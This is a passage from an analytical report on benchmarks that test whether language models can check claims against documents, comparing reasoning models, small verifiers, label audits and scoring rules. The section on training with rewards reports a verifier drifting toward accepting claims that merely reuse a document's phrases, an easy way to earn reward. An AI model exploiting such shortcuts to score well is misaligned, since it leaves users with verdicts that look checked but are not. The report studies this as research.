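| ExpertQA | 74.4 | 80.7 | 6.3 |
| RAGTruth | 80.8 | 85.9 | 5.1 |
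| LFQA | 72.9 | 77.4 | 4.5 |
| HoVer | 76.7 | 80.0 | 3.3 |
| Reveal | 91.0 | 92.1 | 1.1 |
| FactCheck-GPT | 87.9 | 88.0 | 0.1 |
| Average | 76.8 | 84.4 | 7.6 |

The average gain of 7.6 points is substantial and suggests that explicit reasoning helps on these datasets. But if the gains came from better synthesis, we would expect a large one on HoVer, whose claims most clearly require combining evidence, and HoVer's gain is among the smallest.

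The gains correspond better to the amount of text to check. Reveal and FactCheck-GPT, with passages of only about 100 words, hardly improved. Their high starting scores left less room for improvement, but HoVer and LFQA had plenty of room and still gained little. ClaimVerify, WiCE and the two TofuEval sets have the longest documents in the original benchmark, and all four gained at least 8 points. AggreFact-CNN, which has the longest claims, also gained a lot. Thinking may therefore help mostly because the model searches the document more thoroughly and checks each part of the claim.

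Other models show smaller effects. In the same comparison, OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, averaged 76.8, and GPT-4o averaged 76.1. Si and colleagues also report that another small model, their own verifier FaithLens, outperformed the much larger o3 and GPT-5.2. FaithLens has 8 billion parameters and writes an explanation with each verdict.

### Telling a model how to reason

Eliav and colleagues tested whether models do better with instructions on how to reason. In their three-step method, CLATTER, a model splits the claim into parts, looks for a passage that supports or contradicts each part, and accepts the claim only if the document supports every part. A part with no such passage counts as neutral.

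They used 500 items from each of three datasets, half of them supported. Four of their eight models were reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The other four were ordinary models prompted to "think step by step", so the baseline already included some written reasoning.

DeepSeek's models make the most useful pair, because the company built its reasoning model, R1, from the same base model as V3.

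| Accuracy | ClaimVerify | LFQA | TofuEval-MediaSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 66.6% | 80.6% | 77.8% |
| R1 | 69.6% | 80.6% | 71.2% |
| V3 with CLATTER | 73.4% | 84.0% | 77.2% |
| R1 with CLATTER | 75.6% | 84.4% | 77.0% |

Without special instructions, R1 was 3 points better than V3 on one dataset, equal on another and 6.6 points worse on the third. With 500 items, a difference of 3 points could easily be due to chance, but a difference of 6.6 points probably isn't. Across all eight models, the reasoning models averaged 76.3% without special instructions and the ordinary models averaged 75.6%.

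R1's loss on TofuEval-MediaSum is surprising because DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 18 points there with thinking turned on. The two studies used different models and probably different measures and versions of the data. The baselines probably also contributed to the different results, because V3 wrote out some reasoning before its verdict, while V3.2 may have answered directly when thinking was off. If so, a short explanation may provide much of the benefit of lengthy reasoning.

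The CLATTER instructions raised the reasoning models' accuracy by 3.76 points on average and the ordinary models' by about half as much. Eliav and colleagues then added the steps one at a time, using 100 items from each dataset. Averaged over the eight models and three datasets, accuracy changed as follows:

- **No instructions:** 74.1%
- **Splitting the claim:** 73.3%
- **Also distinguishing contradicted from neutral parts:** 75.0%
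- **Also finding a passage for each part:** 76.4%

Splitting alone didn't help, much as Tang and colleagues had found. Scores improved when models also had to find the relevant passage and examine how the document related to each part. These tasks are evidence finding and narrow entailment, the two skills that Rao and Callison-Burch say the benchmark mostly measures.

A manual check of the reasoning supports the same conclusion. Two of the researchers examined how R1 and another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, handled 40 items. The models correctly identified the evidence, or its absence, for about 70% of the parts without instructions and more than 97% with them. Both models always drew the right overall verdict from their verdicts on the parts, with or without instructions, but this isn't much of a test of synthesis because it requires only noticing whether any part has failed.

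The instructions also covered a case where checking each part of a claim separately isn't enough. One document describes two women called Ann Jansson, a footballer and a race walker who won a medal. A claim that the footballer won the medal splits into two parts that each seem supported, but the claim is false because the parts concern different people. The models looked for such conflicts when told to, but found none in the 40 items that the researchers checked by hand. That suggests such items are uncommon, though the sample is too small to show how uncommon.

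CLATTER reports that MiniCheck scored 55.6% on LFQA, which is hard to explain because Tang and colleagues report 85.2% for their 770-million-parameter version. The balanced sample can't account for the gap, because balanced accuracy already corrects for the mix of labels. The comparison with MiniCheck is best ignored, but this doesn't affect the comparisons among the other models.

Instructions can also raise a score just by making a model more willing to reject claims. In *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), GPT-5 identified 32.5% of false scientific claims when given the full study to read, and 74.6% when also given detailed fact-checking instructions. Every claim in that test was false, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%. CLATTER uses balanced samples, so a model can't score well there by rejecting everything.

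### A small verifier with and without rationales

The largest reported benefit from reasoning comes from ThinknCheck, the one-billion-parameter verifier described in the companion paper to the trace study. Rao and colleagues used the 24,100 GPT-4o-mini traces to train one version of Google's Gemma 3 1B to write a short rationale before its verdict, and trained another version on the same items to give only the verdict. Their third test, GSMClaims, contains claims made from school word problems. They report plain accuracy for it because its labels are balanced.

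| Verifier | LLM-AggreFact | SciFact | GSMClaims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, untrained for the task | 55.7% | – | – |
| The same, told to reason step by step | 51.4% | – | – |
| Trained to give only a verdict | 57.5% | 21.7% | 49.4% |
| ThinknCheck, trained to write a rationale first | 78.1% | 64.7% | 52.2% |
| MiniCheck-7B | 77.4% | 50.0% | 51.3% |

Writing a rationale seems to raise the verifier's score on LLM-AggreFact by 20.6 points. Such a large gain would be surprising if the benchmark only required finding and matching a passage. But the same verifier was barely better than guessing on GSMClaims, so it didn't learn to check calculations from writing rationales.

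There are also good reasons to doubt that the 20.6 points measure how much reasoning the benchmark requires. One is that the verdict-only version's score of 57.5% is suspiciously low. The 770-million-parameter MiniCheck writes no rationale and scored 74.7% on the original ten datasets, and two versions with 355 million parameters scored 72.6% and 72.7%. Small models can therefore do well on this benchmark without writing out their reasoning, so the low score probably reflects a problem with how the verdict-only version was trained.

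One possible problem is that a rationale gives the model far more to learn from, because it shows which passage matters and why, while a bare verdict is only one word per example. About 79% of the training claims were probably supported, so a verdict-only model could also have learned to output "yes" most of the time, which would keep its balanced accuracy close to 50%.

Results from Bai and colleagues fit this explanation. They trained an eight-billion-parameter verifier to quote evidence, name the type of error and explain its decision. It averaged 83.7 on their six datasets. A version trained only on the labels "hallucinated" and "no error" averaged 69.9, less than the same base model scored with a simple prompt and no training. But MiniCheck-7B, which had different training data, answers without giving a rationale and averages 81.4. Rationales may therefore be very useful for training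 a verifier but much less necessary when it judges a claim.

The SciFact column raises a separate concern. The verdict-only version scored 21.7%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Reversing all its answers would give

100 − 21.7 = 78.3%

if every answer was a valid "yes" or "no". A weak verifier shouldn't be wrong so consistently. Either something reversed the labels, or the scoring program failed to read many of the answers and counted them as wrong. The same fault could have lowered this version's score on LLM-AggreFact, although its 49.4% on GSMClaims looks like ordinary guessing.

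MiniCheck-7B scored exactly 50.0% on SciFact, the same score a verifier would get by giving the same answer to every item. Wizwand's *Fact-checking on SCIFact*, a page that collects published results, lists MiniCheck at 78.1% in a comparison from February 2025. That comparison may have used a different version of MiniCheck or different items, but the 28-point difference is a further reason not to rely on the SciFact results.

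ThinknCheck's narrow lead over MiniCheck-7B isn't good evidence for the value of reasoning, because its training data could explain the lead more simply. Rao and colleagues trained ThinknCheck on LLM-AggreFact's development set, whose items come from the same datasets as the test items, so the model could have learned each dataset's subject matter and labelling patterns. This doesn't explain the gap between the two ThinknCheck versions, which learned from the same items.

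Rao and colleagues sorted the test items into ten groups by rationale length and found that the middle groups had the highest balanced accuracy. Very short rationales tended to come with wrongly accepted claims, and very long ones with wrongly rejected claims. But harder items may lead the verifier to write more, so these results don't show that long rationales cause errors.

### Training with rewards

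Rao and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers and training favors those that earn a higher reward. The reward was

reward = 0.5 × format + accuracy

The format term was +1 if the response contained both a rationale and a verdict, and −1 if it didn't. The accuracy term depended only on the verdict and gave about 3.7 times as much weight to unsupported claims because there were fewer of them.

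Applying this training to ThinknCheck lowered its score from 78.1% to 74.2%. In the outputs, the researchers found more "yes" answers to claims that reused the document's phrases, even though the weighting should have discouraged the model from accepting unsupported claims.

The drift suggests that word overlap is an easy way to earn rewards on this data, though not the best way, since the score fell. The experiment lasted only 400 training steps, and Rao and colleagues caution that other rewards or longer training might give different results. Si and colleagues, for example, added a reward for explanations that helped an untrained model reach the right verdict. A verifier that only matched shared phrases would earn that reward less easily.

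Adding relevant examples helped more than rewards did. ThinknCheck-Science, a version trained on 614 additional SciFact items and 398 from GSMClaims, scored 61.0% on GSMClaims and 79.2% on LLM-AggreFact. The improvement on GSMClaims may be partly memorization. The set has 2,634 items, so the 398 make up 15.1% of it. If they remained in the test, a verifier that had memorized them and got 52.2% of the others right would score

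15.1 + 0.849 × 52.2 = 59.4%

without having become any better at arithmetic.

### Why similar scores are ambiguous

When a small verifier and a much stronger reasoner get similar scores, the benchmark may contain few items that require reasoning. Incorrect labels could also be hiding the stronger model's advantage. A simple model shows how the two explanations combine. Let *r* be the share of items that require reasoning, *d* the difference between the two models' true accuracy on those items, and *e* the share of labels that are wrong. If the models do equally well on all other items and the wrong labels are spread at random, then

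observed gap = (1 − 2*e*) × *r* × *d*

The same gap can arise in quite different benchmarks:

| Items that require reasoning | Difference on those items | Wrong labels | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 points | 0% | 5 points |
| 12.5% | 50 points | 10% | 5 points |
| 20% | 50 points | 25% | 5 points |

Random labeling errors shrink the gap between two models' scores but can't remove it unless half the labels are wrong. With 10% wrong, the stronger model would keep four-fifths of its lead. Careless annotation is therefore unlikely to explain by itself why the models score nearly the same.

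Labeling errors do much more damage when they are concentrated on difficult items. Suppose 10 of 100 claims contain a subtle error, and two verifiers do equally well on the other 90. The careful verifier rejects all 10, and the superficial one accepts them all. If annotators overlooked the error in 5 of the 10, each verifier agrees with the label on 5, and their total scores are equal. Only 5% of the labels are wrong, but they hide the difference in ability. This could realistically happen, because hurried annotators often mislabel the same items that superficial verifiers get wrong.

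Similar scores could also mean that neither model has the skill in question. This was plausible for 2024 models but is unlikely for GPT-5, which can easily do the arithmetic in school word problems.

Rescoring the models with corrected labels can help distinguish between the two main explanations for the stronger model's small lead. If the lead grows, label errors were hiding part of it. If it stays small, the items probably don't require much reasoning.

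## What corrected labels and harder claims change

Seo and colleagues corrected the labels on a sample of benchmark items, rescored the verifiers, and checked whether stronger models led by more on claims that need several steps of inference. On LLM-AggreFact items, the best model's lead over MiniCheck-7B grew by about one point after the corrections. On the hardest claims, its lead was more than four times as large.

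### Auditing the labels

The sample contains 1,749 items from 14 benchmarks. Eleven are the datasets in LLM-AggreFact. The other three are SciFact, which has scientific claims; HoVer, whose claims combine facts from several Wikipedia articles; and CoverBench, whose claims concern tables, long documents and specialist texts. HoVer supplied 300 items, CoverBench 265 and each of the other 12 benchmarks about 100, with nearly equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims.

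The candidate claims first went through two filters. In one, Llama 3.1 405B read each claim without its document and rejected those too vague to check, such as "The band will be inducted anyway." This removed about 42% of the candidates, but some datasets lost far more than others. In a trial with 100 claims from each dataset, 94 from Reveal passed and only 15 from RAGTruth. RAGTruth makes up about half of LLM-AggreFact, so the sample isn't representative of the benchmark's items.

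The second filter, which removed claims that repeated the document almost word for word, took out only another 3%. So if most items need only direct extraction, as Rao and Callison-Burch argue, a verifier must usually recognize a paraphrase rather than a copied sentence.

The audit then had three steps:

1. GPT-4o, o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B judged every item and explained their verdicts. On 40% of items, at least one of them disagreed with the human label.
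2. GPT-4o-mini checked whether each dissenting explanation covered the whole claim, fitted its own verdict and contained only sound steps. Explanations for 344 items passed all three checks.
3. Two of the researchers read each of these items along with the model's explanation. They decided whether the reasoning was correct and whether any point was debatable.

They found 117 mislabelled items (6.7% of the sample) and 159 ambiguous ones (9.1%). The model was wrong in the other 68 cases, so the original label was clearly right for only about one in five of the objections that survived the automatic checks. The decisions were difficult. The two readers initially agreed on just 52.4% of items, and the team went back over many of the disagreements.

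The 159 ambiguous items became a separate set, GrayFacts. The remaining 1,590, with corrected labels, became ClearFacts. Seo and colleagues warn against applying the combined 16% to the full datasets, because they had filtered and balanced the sample.

The procedure favours language models because it could find an error only where one of the four models disagreed with the label, and because the readers saw the model's argument before deciding. The researchers left those four models out of their ranking but included o1, which comes from the same company as two of them.

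The original annotators had more often rejected a claim that the document supports, or arguably supports, than accepted one that it doesn't. The LLM-AggreFact part of the sample began with 547 supported and 547 unsupported claims, and after the audit it had 569 supported and 414 unsupported.

### Kinds of ambiguity

Seo and colleagues sorted the ambiguous items by the main cause of the doubt.

| Kind | Share | Example |
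|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | The claim gives a person's full name and the document gives only part of it |
| Linguistic | 29.6% | A betting company calls its offensive tweet a joke and says it meant no offence; the claim says it apologized |
| Knowledge | 20.1% | The claim says the Araona language has the Spanish ñ; the document lists only the phonetic symbol for that sound |
| Numerical | 10.1% | The document gives 1000.3 and the claim gives 1000 |
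| Other | 2.5% | – |

The temperature conversion in the boiling-point example would probably fall under knowledge.

*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate label for summary sentences that can be verified only with outside knowledge. Its dataset contains 2,044 annotated sentences from 412 machine-written summaries. In one case, the document says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus first wore a green jacket in 1963 and collected his sixth in 1986, and the summary says he won the Masters Tournament six times. Only a reader who knows that Masters winners receive a green jacket can confirm this. About 9% of the sentences needed outside knowledge, and fewer than 1% were open to more than one reading.

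They also distinguished two kinds of support. A sentence is explicitly supported if the document contains an equivalent of every event, relation and state in it, and implicitly supported if it follows from the document in some other way. 61% of all sentences had explicit support and 13% had implicit support, so about five in six supported sentences restated the document. This agrees with the trace study's main finding, but it comes from people reading the documents, not from a model's account of its own reasoning. An explicitly supported sentence may still draw on several passages, because each event in it can come from a different part of the document.

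### Effects on the rankings

Seo and colleagues ranked nine verifiers by macro F1 before and after the audit. "R1" marks versions of Llama and Qwen trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's reasoning model. The column for LLM-AggreFact items comes from the paper's appendix.

| Verifier | Whole sample, before | Whole sample, after | LLM-AggreFact items, after | GrayFacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) | 88.1 | 26.7 |
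| MiniCheck-7B | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) | 86.7 | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) | 85.4 | 9.4 |
| R1 Qwen 32B | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) | 84.3 | 8.7 |
| R1 Llama 70B | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) | 81.7 | 11.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68.9 (6th) | 81.2 (6th) | 81.8 | 7.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.7 (7th) | 79.5 (7th) | 80.2 | 10.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.9 (8th) | 78.1 (8th) | 77.7 | 8.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 (9th) | 67.2 (9th) | 63.7 | 13.5 |

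MiniCheck-7B fell from second place to fifth. The half-point gap between fourth and fifth is too small to mean much, but MiniCheck-7B also went from 0.7 points ahead of o1 to 4.2 points behind it.

That reversal depends on HoVer and CoverBench, the datasets from outside LLM-AggreFact. On the LLM-AggreFact items alone, MiniCheck-7B ranked second both before and after the audit, though its lead over o1 shrank from 4.3 points to 1.3. Correcting the labels therefore doesn't by itself overturn its good result on the benchmark, and it drops to fifth only when the other two datasets are included.

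Random labelling errors couldn't have reversed the order, because by the formula given earlier, an error rate of 6.7% would only have cut a 4.2-point lead to about 3.6. The errors and ambiguous items must have been concentrated where the two verifiers differ, and one difference is strictness. According to the appendix, o1 accepted about 86% of the GrayFacts claims, while MiniCheck-7B accepted 56%. Since o1 accepted so many and scored so low, most of those claims must originally have been labelled "unsupported". A stricter verifier would therefore have matched more of the labels, whether or not it reasoned better.

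The way items were selected for GrayFacts also helps explain why o1 scored 9.4 on it and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B scored 13.5, both worse than random guessing. An item could enter GrayFacts only if at least one of four strong models had already disagreed with its label, and models that resemble those four will disagree too. Seo and colleagues suspect that the source datasets also follow different conventions for doubtful cases.

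A model's score also depends on its instructions. In the ranking above, the prompt allowed the general-purpose models to accept a claim that the document only strongly implied. A second prompt contained nine worked examples and instructed them to reject a claim if any part of its information was missing from the document. With the second prompt, o1 accepted only about 60% of the GrayFacts claims, and its score on the corrected LLM-AggreFact items rose from 85.4 to 90.9. Seo and colleagues credit the examples, but the stricter rule may account for part of the gain.

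Faulty labels also limit how high any verifier can score. If *m* is the share of mislabelled items and *a* the share of ambiguous ones, a perfect verifier that matches half the ambiguous labels gets

highest expected accuracy = 1 − *m* − *a*/2 = 1 − 0.067 − 0.0455 ≈ 89%

None of the nine verifiers came near this limit before the audit. The limit matters more for newer models, because two verifiers that both score in the high 80s on uncorrected labels could differ considerably in how well they reason.

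Ding and colleagues found much larger differences between verifiers after setting aside the unclear sentences. GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 82.5% and MiniCheck-7B 60.8%. Both accepted about 95% of the faithful sentences, but GPT-5 caught 71.0% of the unfaithful ones and MiniCheck-7B only 25.7%. GPT-5 had some advantages, because it was one of the models that flagged possible label errors for the annotators and its prompt contained the annotators' definitions.

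DeepSeek's models, which weren't used to check the labels, differed almost as much. The reasoning model R1 scored 79.3% and V3 scored 60.4%. Explicit reasoning can evidently help a lot even on ordinary summaries, where many errors can be detected without synthesis. In one example, the fighter José Aldo is making the eighth defence of his title, according to the document, but the summary attributes that defence to his opponent.

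### How HoVer makes claims harder

*HoVer* (Jiang, Bordia and colleagues, 2020) introduces a dataset of about 26,000 claims that need evidence from two, three or four Wikipedia articles. Workers turned existing two-article questions and answers into claims, then lengthened some by replacing a name with a description from another article. One original claim is that Patrick Carpentier drives a Ford Fusion, a car introduced for model year 2006, in a NASCAR series. The three-article version replaces his name with "The Rookie of The Year in the 1997 CART season". The four-article version also replaces "Ford Fusion" with a description of it as the model of car that another driver, Trevor Bayne, drives.

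To check the longest version, a verifier must identify the driver from one article and the car from another before looking for the fact that connects them. No single article is enough to check the claim, and the parts can't be judged separately. This is evidence synthesis as this report uses the term, although it rarely involves calculation.

People and programs produced unsupported claims by swapping names or words in the originals, adding or removing negation, and making statements more specific or more general. Five workers labelled each claim, and they often disagreed about whether it was refuted or merely lacked evidence. In a check of 100 claims, a new annotator matched the majority label only 63% of the time, but 90% of the time once Jiang and colleagues merged those two labels.

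Finding the articles was a large part of the difficulty. The table shows how often a keyword search found every article a supported claim needed, and how accurately BERT judged claims with and without the correct evidence.

| Articles needed | All found in the top 100 results | BERT, claim only | BERT, correct evidence supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.0% | 57.5% | 79.8% |
| 3 | 39.2% | 67.7% | 83.5% |
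| 4 | 15.6% | 63.6% | 78.6% |

In HoVer, search did much worse as claims required more articles, but when BERT was given the evidence, it did about as well on claims that required four articles as on those that required two. A grounding benchmark supplies the evidence, so it doesn't test search, the part of HoVer that clearly gets harder with more articles.

The flat accuracy is a little misleading, however, because the wording of the longer claims contained more clues to their labels. The evidence raised BERT's accuracy by 22.3 points on two-article claims, but by only 15.8 and 15.0 points on the longer ones. The additional connections may have been harder for BERT, and the clues in the wording may have offset that difficulty. People who had the evidence judged 90.0% of a sample of 100 claims correctly.

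### How CoverBench makes claims harder

Jacovi, Ambar and colleagues (2024), in *CoverBench*, assembled 733 items from nine datasets, most of which were originally tests of question answering.

| Source | Material | Share of items | Mean tokens per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feverous | Wikipedia pages with tables | 16.5% | 5,204 |
| PubMedQA | biomedical abstracts | 16.2% | 360 |
| FinQA | financial reports with tables | 16.0% | 1,252 |
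| TabFact | Wikipedia tables | 15.3% | 1,239 |
| ContractNLI | non-disclosure agreements | 12.1% | 2,572 |
| MultiHiertt | long financial documents with several tables | 8.2% | 4,829 |
| HybridQA | Wikipedia text and tables | 5.9% | 19,297 |
| QRData | statistical data tables | 5.5% | 5,512 |
| TACT | texts on many subjects, with questions that need calculation | 4.4% | 314 |

The researchers chose many of the items because they require inference. For FinQA, they kept only questions that take at least two steps of calculation, and for TabFact they picked claims that depend on several cells of a table. One TabFact claim is that one band's record came out five months and two days after another's. The table gives only the two dates, so the verifier has to find both and subtract.

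The false claims are also harder to check than simple edits would be. Where a source had only questions with correct answers, the researchers collected wrong answers from GPT-4o and two smaller models and turned them into claims. A wrong total from a real attempt at a calculation usually looks plausible, so a verifier may have to redo the calculation to reject it.

They then selected difficult items, choosing those on which two small models disagreed and those that both got wrong when they saw only the claim. Simply taking the items that models got wrong would have collected labelling errors too. The second rule removes claims that a model can guess, but it also favours claims for which the obvious guess is wrong, and that difficulty doesn't come from reasoning. Gemini 1.5 Pro had a macro F1 of 62.1 on the selected items, compared with 68.8 on a random sample from the same pool.

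Gemini 1.5 Pro scored highest of the models Jacovi and colleagues tested on CoverBench. Most of the others scored close to 50, the level of random guessing. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised scores by only 0.1 to 3.2 points among the models that were not used to select the items.

### The gap on easier and harder claims

Seo and colleagues compared MiniCheck-7B with their best performer, o1 given the nine worked examples. Their main table and appendix give different macro F1 scores for the same groups.

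| Items | MiniCheck-7B, main table | o1, main table | MiniCheck-7B, appendix | o1, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-AggreFact | 82.0 | 85.4 | 86.7 | 90.9 |
| HoVer | 74.9 | 85.3 | 76.8 | 87.9 |
| CoverBench | 59.3 | 75.1 | 60.0 | 78.5 |
| Average weighted by group size | 77.8 | 84.3 | 81.1 | 88.6 |

The averages in the last row are calculated from the group scores, including those for SciFact, which the main table gives as 89.8 for MiniCheck-7B and 93.2 for o1. Seo and colleagues report overall scores of 81.2 for MiniCheck-7B and 88.7 for o1, which are consistent with the appendix but not with the main table. In the main table, o1's overall score is higher than its score on every group except SciFact, the smallest group. The main table's group scores are close to the appendix's scores for the uncorrected labels, so they may come from an earlier version of the data.

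The main conclusion holds with either set of figures. o1 leads by 3.4 points on LLM-AggreFact items, 10.4 on HoVer and 15.8 on CoverBench in the main table, and by 4.2, 11.1 and 18.5 in the appendix.

According to the appendix, correcting the labels widened o1's lead over MiniCheck-7B on LLM-AggreFact items from 3.0 points to 4.2. Label errors were therefore hiding some of o1's advantage, but the lead grows much more when the claims are harder. MiniCheck-7B lacks some ability that matters a great deal on CoverBench but only a little on LLM-AggreFact.

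### Training a small verifier on multi-step claims

If that ability is multi-step inference, training on multi-step claims should help with the harder items and have little effect on the others. Seo and colleagues tested this with ClearCheck, a verifier based on Llama 3.1 8B. They had a larger Llama model extract a fact from a Wikipedia article, write a question about it, and answer it from another article. For example, the question for "Computers can execute programs" might be "What is a program?" After several rounds, the model wrote a claim that drew on all the collected facts. To make unsupported versions, it left out some of the articles or changed a detail in the claim.

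One version of the verifier was trained on 57,000 examples from ANLI, an entailment dataset. ClearCheck was trained on those examples and 25,200 of the new ones.

| Training data | LLM-AggreFact | SciFact | HoVer | CoverBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI only | 80.8 | 86.5 | 75.6 | 58.5 |
| ANLI and multi-step claims | 81.1 | 87.5 | 81.0 | 66.0 |

The new examples raised the CoverBench score by 7.5 points and the HoVer score by 5.4, but the LLM-AggreFact score by only 0.3. This is good evidence that this kind of inference rarely improves a score on LLM-AggreFact. The scores come from the same main table as before and can't be checked against the appendix, which has no group scores for the ANLI-only version.

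ClearCheck can write out its reasoning before giving a verdict or give the verdict directly, and it scores 83.8 overall either way. In the appendix results for CoverBench, where many claims take several steps to check, the direct verdicts scored slightly higher, at 69.0 versus 67.9.

Written reasoning was still useful in training. A version trained on the same claims but with only direct answers scored 80.9, no better than the ANLI-only version's 81.1. The multi-step claims seem to have helped only when the training data also included written reasoning about them.

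### Two scores for MiniCheck-7B on SciFact

Seo and colleagues report a macro F1 of 89.8 for MiniCheck-7B on SciFact, while Rao and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 50.0% for the same model in the ThinknCheck paper.

The different measures can't explain this disagreement. If MiniCheck-7B scored 50.0% by giving every item the same answer, doing the same on Seo's 42 supported and 47 unsupported claims would give it a macro F1 of 32 or 35, depending on the answer. Converting to the same measure would then widen the disagreement.

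The choice of items doesn't explain it either. Rao and colleagues used SciFact's development set, and Seo and colleagues used 89 items that had passed their filters. When Seo and colleagues tried the filters on 100 SciFact claims, the filters removed 29. Even if MiniCheck-7B got every claim the filters would remove wrong and about 90% of the rest right, its accuracy would still be about 64%.

A fault in one team's setup most likely explains the gap, and the lower figure, 50.0%, looks more suspect. It comes from the same set of results as the implausible 21.7% for ThinknCheck's verdict-only version. Llama 3.1 8B scored 86.0 on the corrected SciFact items with no special training, so a score near 90 for a specialized verifier isn't surprising.

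The conclusion that written rationales help a small verifier generalize to science depends on MiniCheck-7B's lower score, 50.0%. If that score is right, ThinknCheck's 64.7% is 14.7 points higher, but if MiniCheck-7B's true score is near 90%, ThinknCheck is well behind. A fault in the setup could also have distorted the counts of ThinknCheck's errors on scientific claims.

The higher figure supports the smaller point that MiniCheck-7B does nearly as well as o1 on scientific claims. The gaps on HoVer and CoverBench don't depend on either figure.

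### Newer models on harder claims

Si and colleagues tested more recent models on HoVer. GPT-5.2 had a macro F1 of 82.9, GPT-4.1 82.6, o3 81.1 and MiniCheck-7B 74.9. GPT-5.2 led MiniCheck-7B by 8.0 points on HoVer and by an average of 5.2 points on the eleven LLM-AggreFact datasets. Their small verifier, FaithLens, matched GPT-5.2 on HoVer, so a model doesn't need to be large to do well on these claims.

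GPT-5.2's true accuracy may be higher than its score, because the score may be based on uncorrected labels. Si and colleagues say they used the cleaned data from Seo's team, but their HoVer scores closely match the results Seo's team got on the uncorrected labels.

| Verifier | Si and colleagues | Seo and colleagues, uncorrected | Seo and colleagues, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.6 | 73.2 | 78.2 |
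| o3-mini | 78.5 | 78.2 | 83.1 |
| o1 | 79.9 | 79.5 | 84.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.2 | 79.9 | 82.9 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 74.9 | 75.2 | 76.8 |

Llama 3.1 405B doesn't fit the pattern, and differences in prompts could explain some of the resemblance. But if GPT-5.2's HoVer score was based on the uncorrected labels, several points of its apparent error may come from mistakes in the data.

*ClaimDB* (2026) goes further than CoverBench by testing claims against large databases, which a model has to query with software tools. Of 30 models, 17 stayed below 55% accuracy. The top three, in order, were gpt-5-mini, claude-haiku-4.5 and gemini-3-flash. All are small versions of their makers' models, so the ranking is weak evidence of what the strongest current systems could do. Without tools, gpt-5-mini was right only 36.7% of the time, close to guessing among three labels, so it couldn't have relied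 on remembered facts.

### Reasoning, tables or length

HoVer's evidence is ordinary Wikipedia prose, so format is unlikely to explain the gap there. CoverBench is harder to interpret because a verifier that could do the calculation might still fail by misreading a table or losing track of a long text. About 72% of its items come from sources with tables, most of the tables are written in one of three computer formats chosen at random, and the documents average 3,500 tokens.

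If reasoning is the main obstacle, models trained to reason should gain more on CoverBench than on other benchmarks. The appendix to Seo and colleagues' paper allows a rough test because it includes two models, each in an ordinary version and a version trained on R1's reasoning. The figures are the R1-trained version's gain in macro F1 over the ordinary version, using the corrected labels.

| Model and prompt | LLM-AggreFact | HoVer | CoverBench |
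|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, no examples | 4.0 | 2.3 | 6.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, nine examples | 1.1 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, no examples | 2.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, nine examples | 1.9 | 0.7 | 5.4 |
| Average | 2.4 | 1.3 | 3.9 |

The average gain was largest on CoverBench, which requires the most calculation, and smallest on HoVer. Each of those two groups has fewer than 300 items, so the order could partly be due to chance. ClearCheck's improvement is stronger evidence, because its additional training claims came from Wikipedia articles but still raised its score on a benchmark made up mostly of tables.

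Results on other datasets also suggest that tables alone aren't the obstacle. *A Multi-Agent Approach for Claim Verification from Tabular Data Documents* (2026) tested a system in which several copies of a model divide up the work of checking a claim. With a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, the system scored 0.90 on SemTab, a set of claims about tables, but 0.76 on FinDVer, which mixes tables with paragraphs. The two datasets differ in other ways, but the lower score on FinDVer fits the idea that connecting different parts of a document is harder than reading a table.

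More text can even improve accuracy. On *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark of claims from peer review, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.816 when given only the correct paragraph and 0.860 when given ten retrieved passages, apparently because the surrounding text helped it confirm supported claims.

Ten passages are still much shorter than an average HybridQA document, which has 19,297 tokens, and very long inputs can cause additional failures. In *ClaimDB*, one careless query could return hundreds of thousands of tokens, and models increasingly lost focus as their sessions with the database grew longer. A model may therefore reach a wrong verdict because it handled the database poorly, even when the inference from the right rows would have been simple.

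## When the benchmark itself relies on a judge model

In most of the benchmarks discussed so far, a model judges whether a document supports a claim that someone else wrote. In FACTS Grounding, the model writes the claims and judge models check them. A high score is therefore evidence of how faithfully a model writes, but provides little evidence of how well it verifies. The judges' mistakes also affect the score.

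### How FACTS Grounding scores an answer

The benchmark in Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024) has 1,719 prompts, of which 860 are public. Outside annotators wrote each prompt around a document from the web. The documents average about 2,500 tokens, far below the 32,000-token limit. Medicine accounts for 29.0% of the prompts and law for 22.3%. About three-fifths of the prompts require the model to find facts or to find and summarize them.

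Scoring has five steps:

1. The model receives a document, a user's request and an instruction to use only that document. One request asks for the outcomes of a French study of pregnancies in women over 40.
2. The model writes a long answer.
3. Each judge model checks whether the answer meets the request. In the original version, if all the judges find major problems, the answer fails, however accurate it is.
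4. Each judge decides whether the document supports the answer. One unsupported claim fails the whole answer, although greetings and opinions need no support.
5. Each judge's score is the percentage of answers it passes, and the average of the judges' scores is the model's result.

The 2024 version used Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judges. The 2025 version has the same prompts but uses Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 as judges, with slightly reworded instructions. Google DeepMind (2025) gave Kaggle, the data-science platform that hosts the leaderboard, control of the private prompts and the testing.

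### Why the score rewards restraint

A model can do well by finding the right passages and paraphrasing them closely, without ever having to spot an error in someone else's text. It also has to leave out outside knowledge, because an answer can fail for including a true statement that isn't in the document.

It also helps to write less. If the document supports each claim with probability *s*, independently of the others, an answer with *n* claims is fully grounded with probability

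*s*ⁿ

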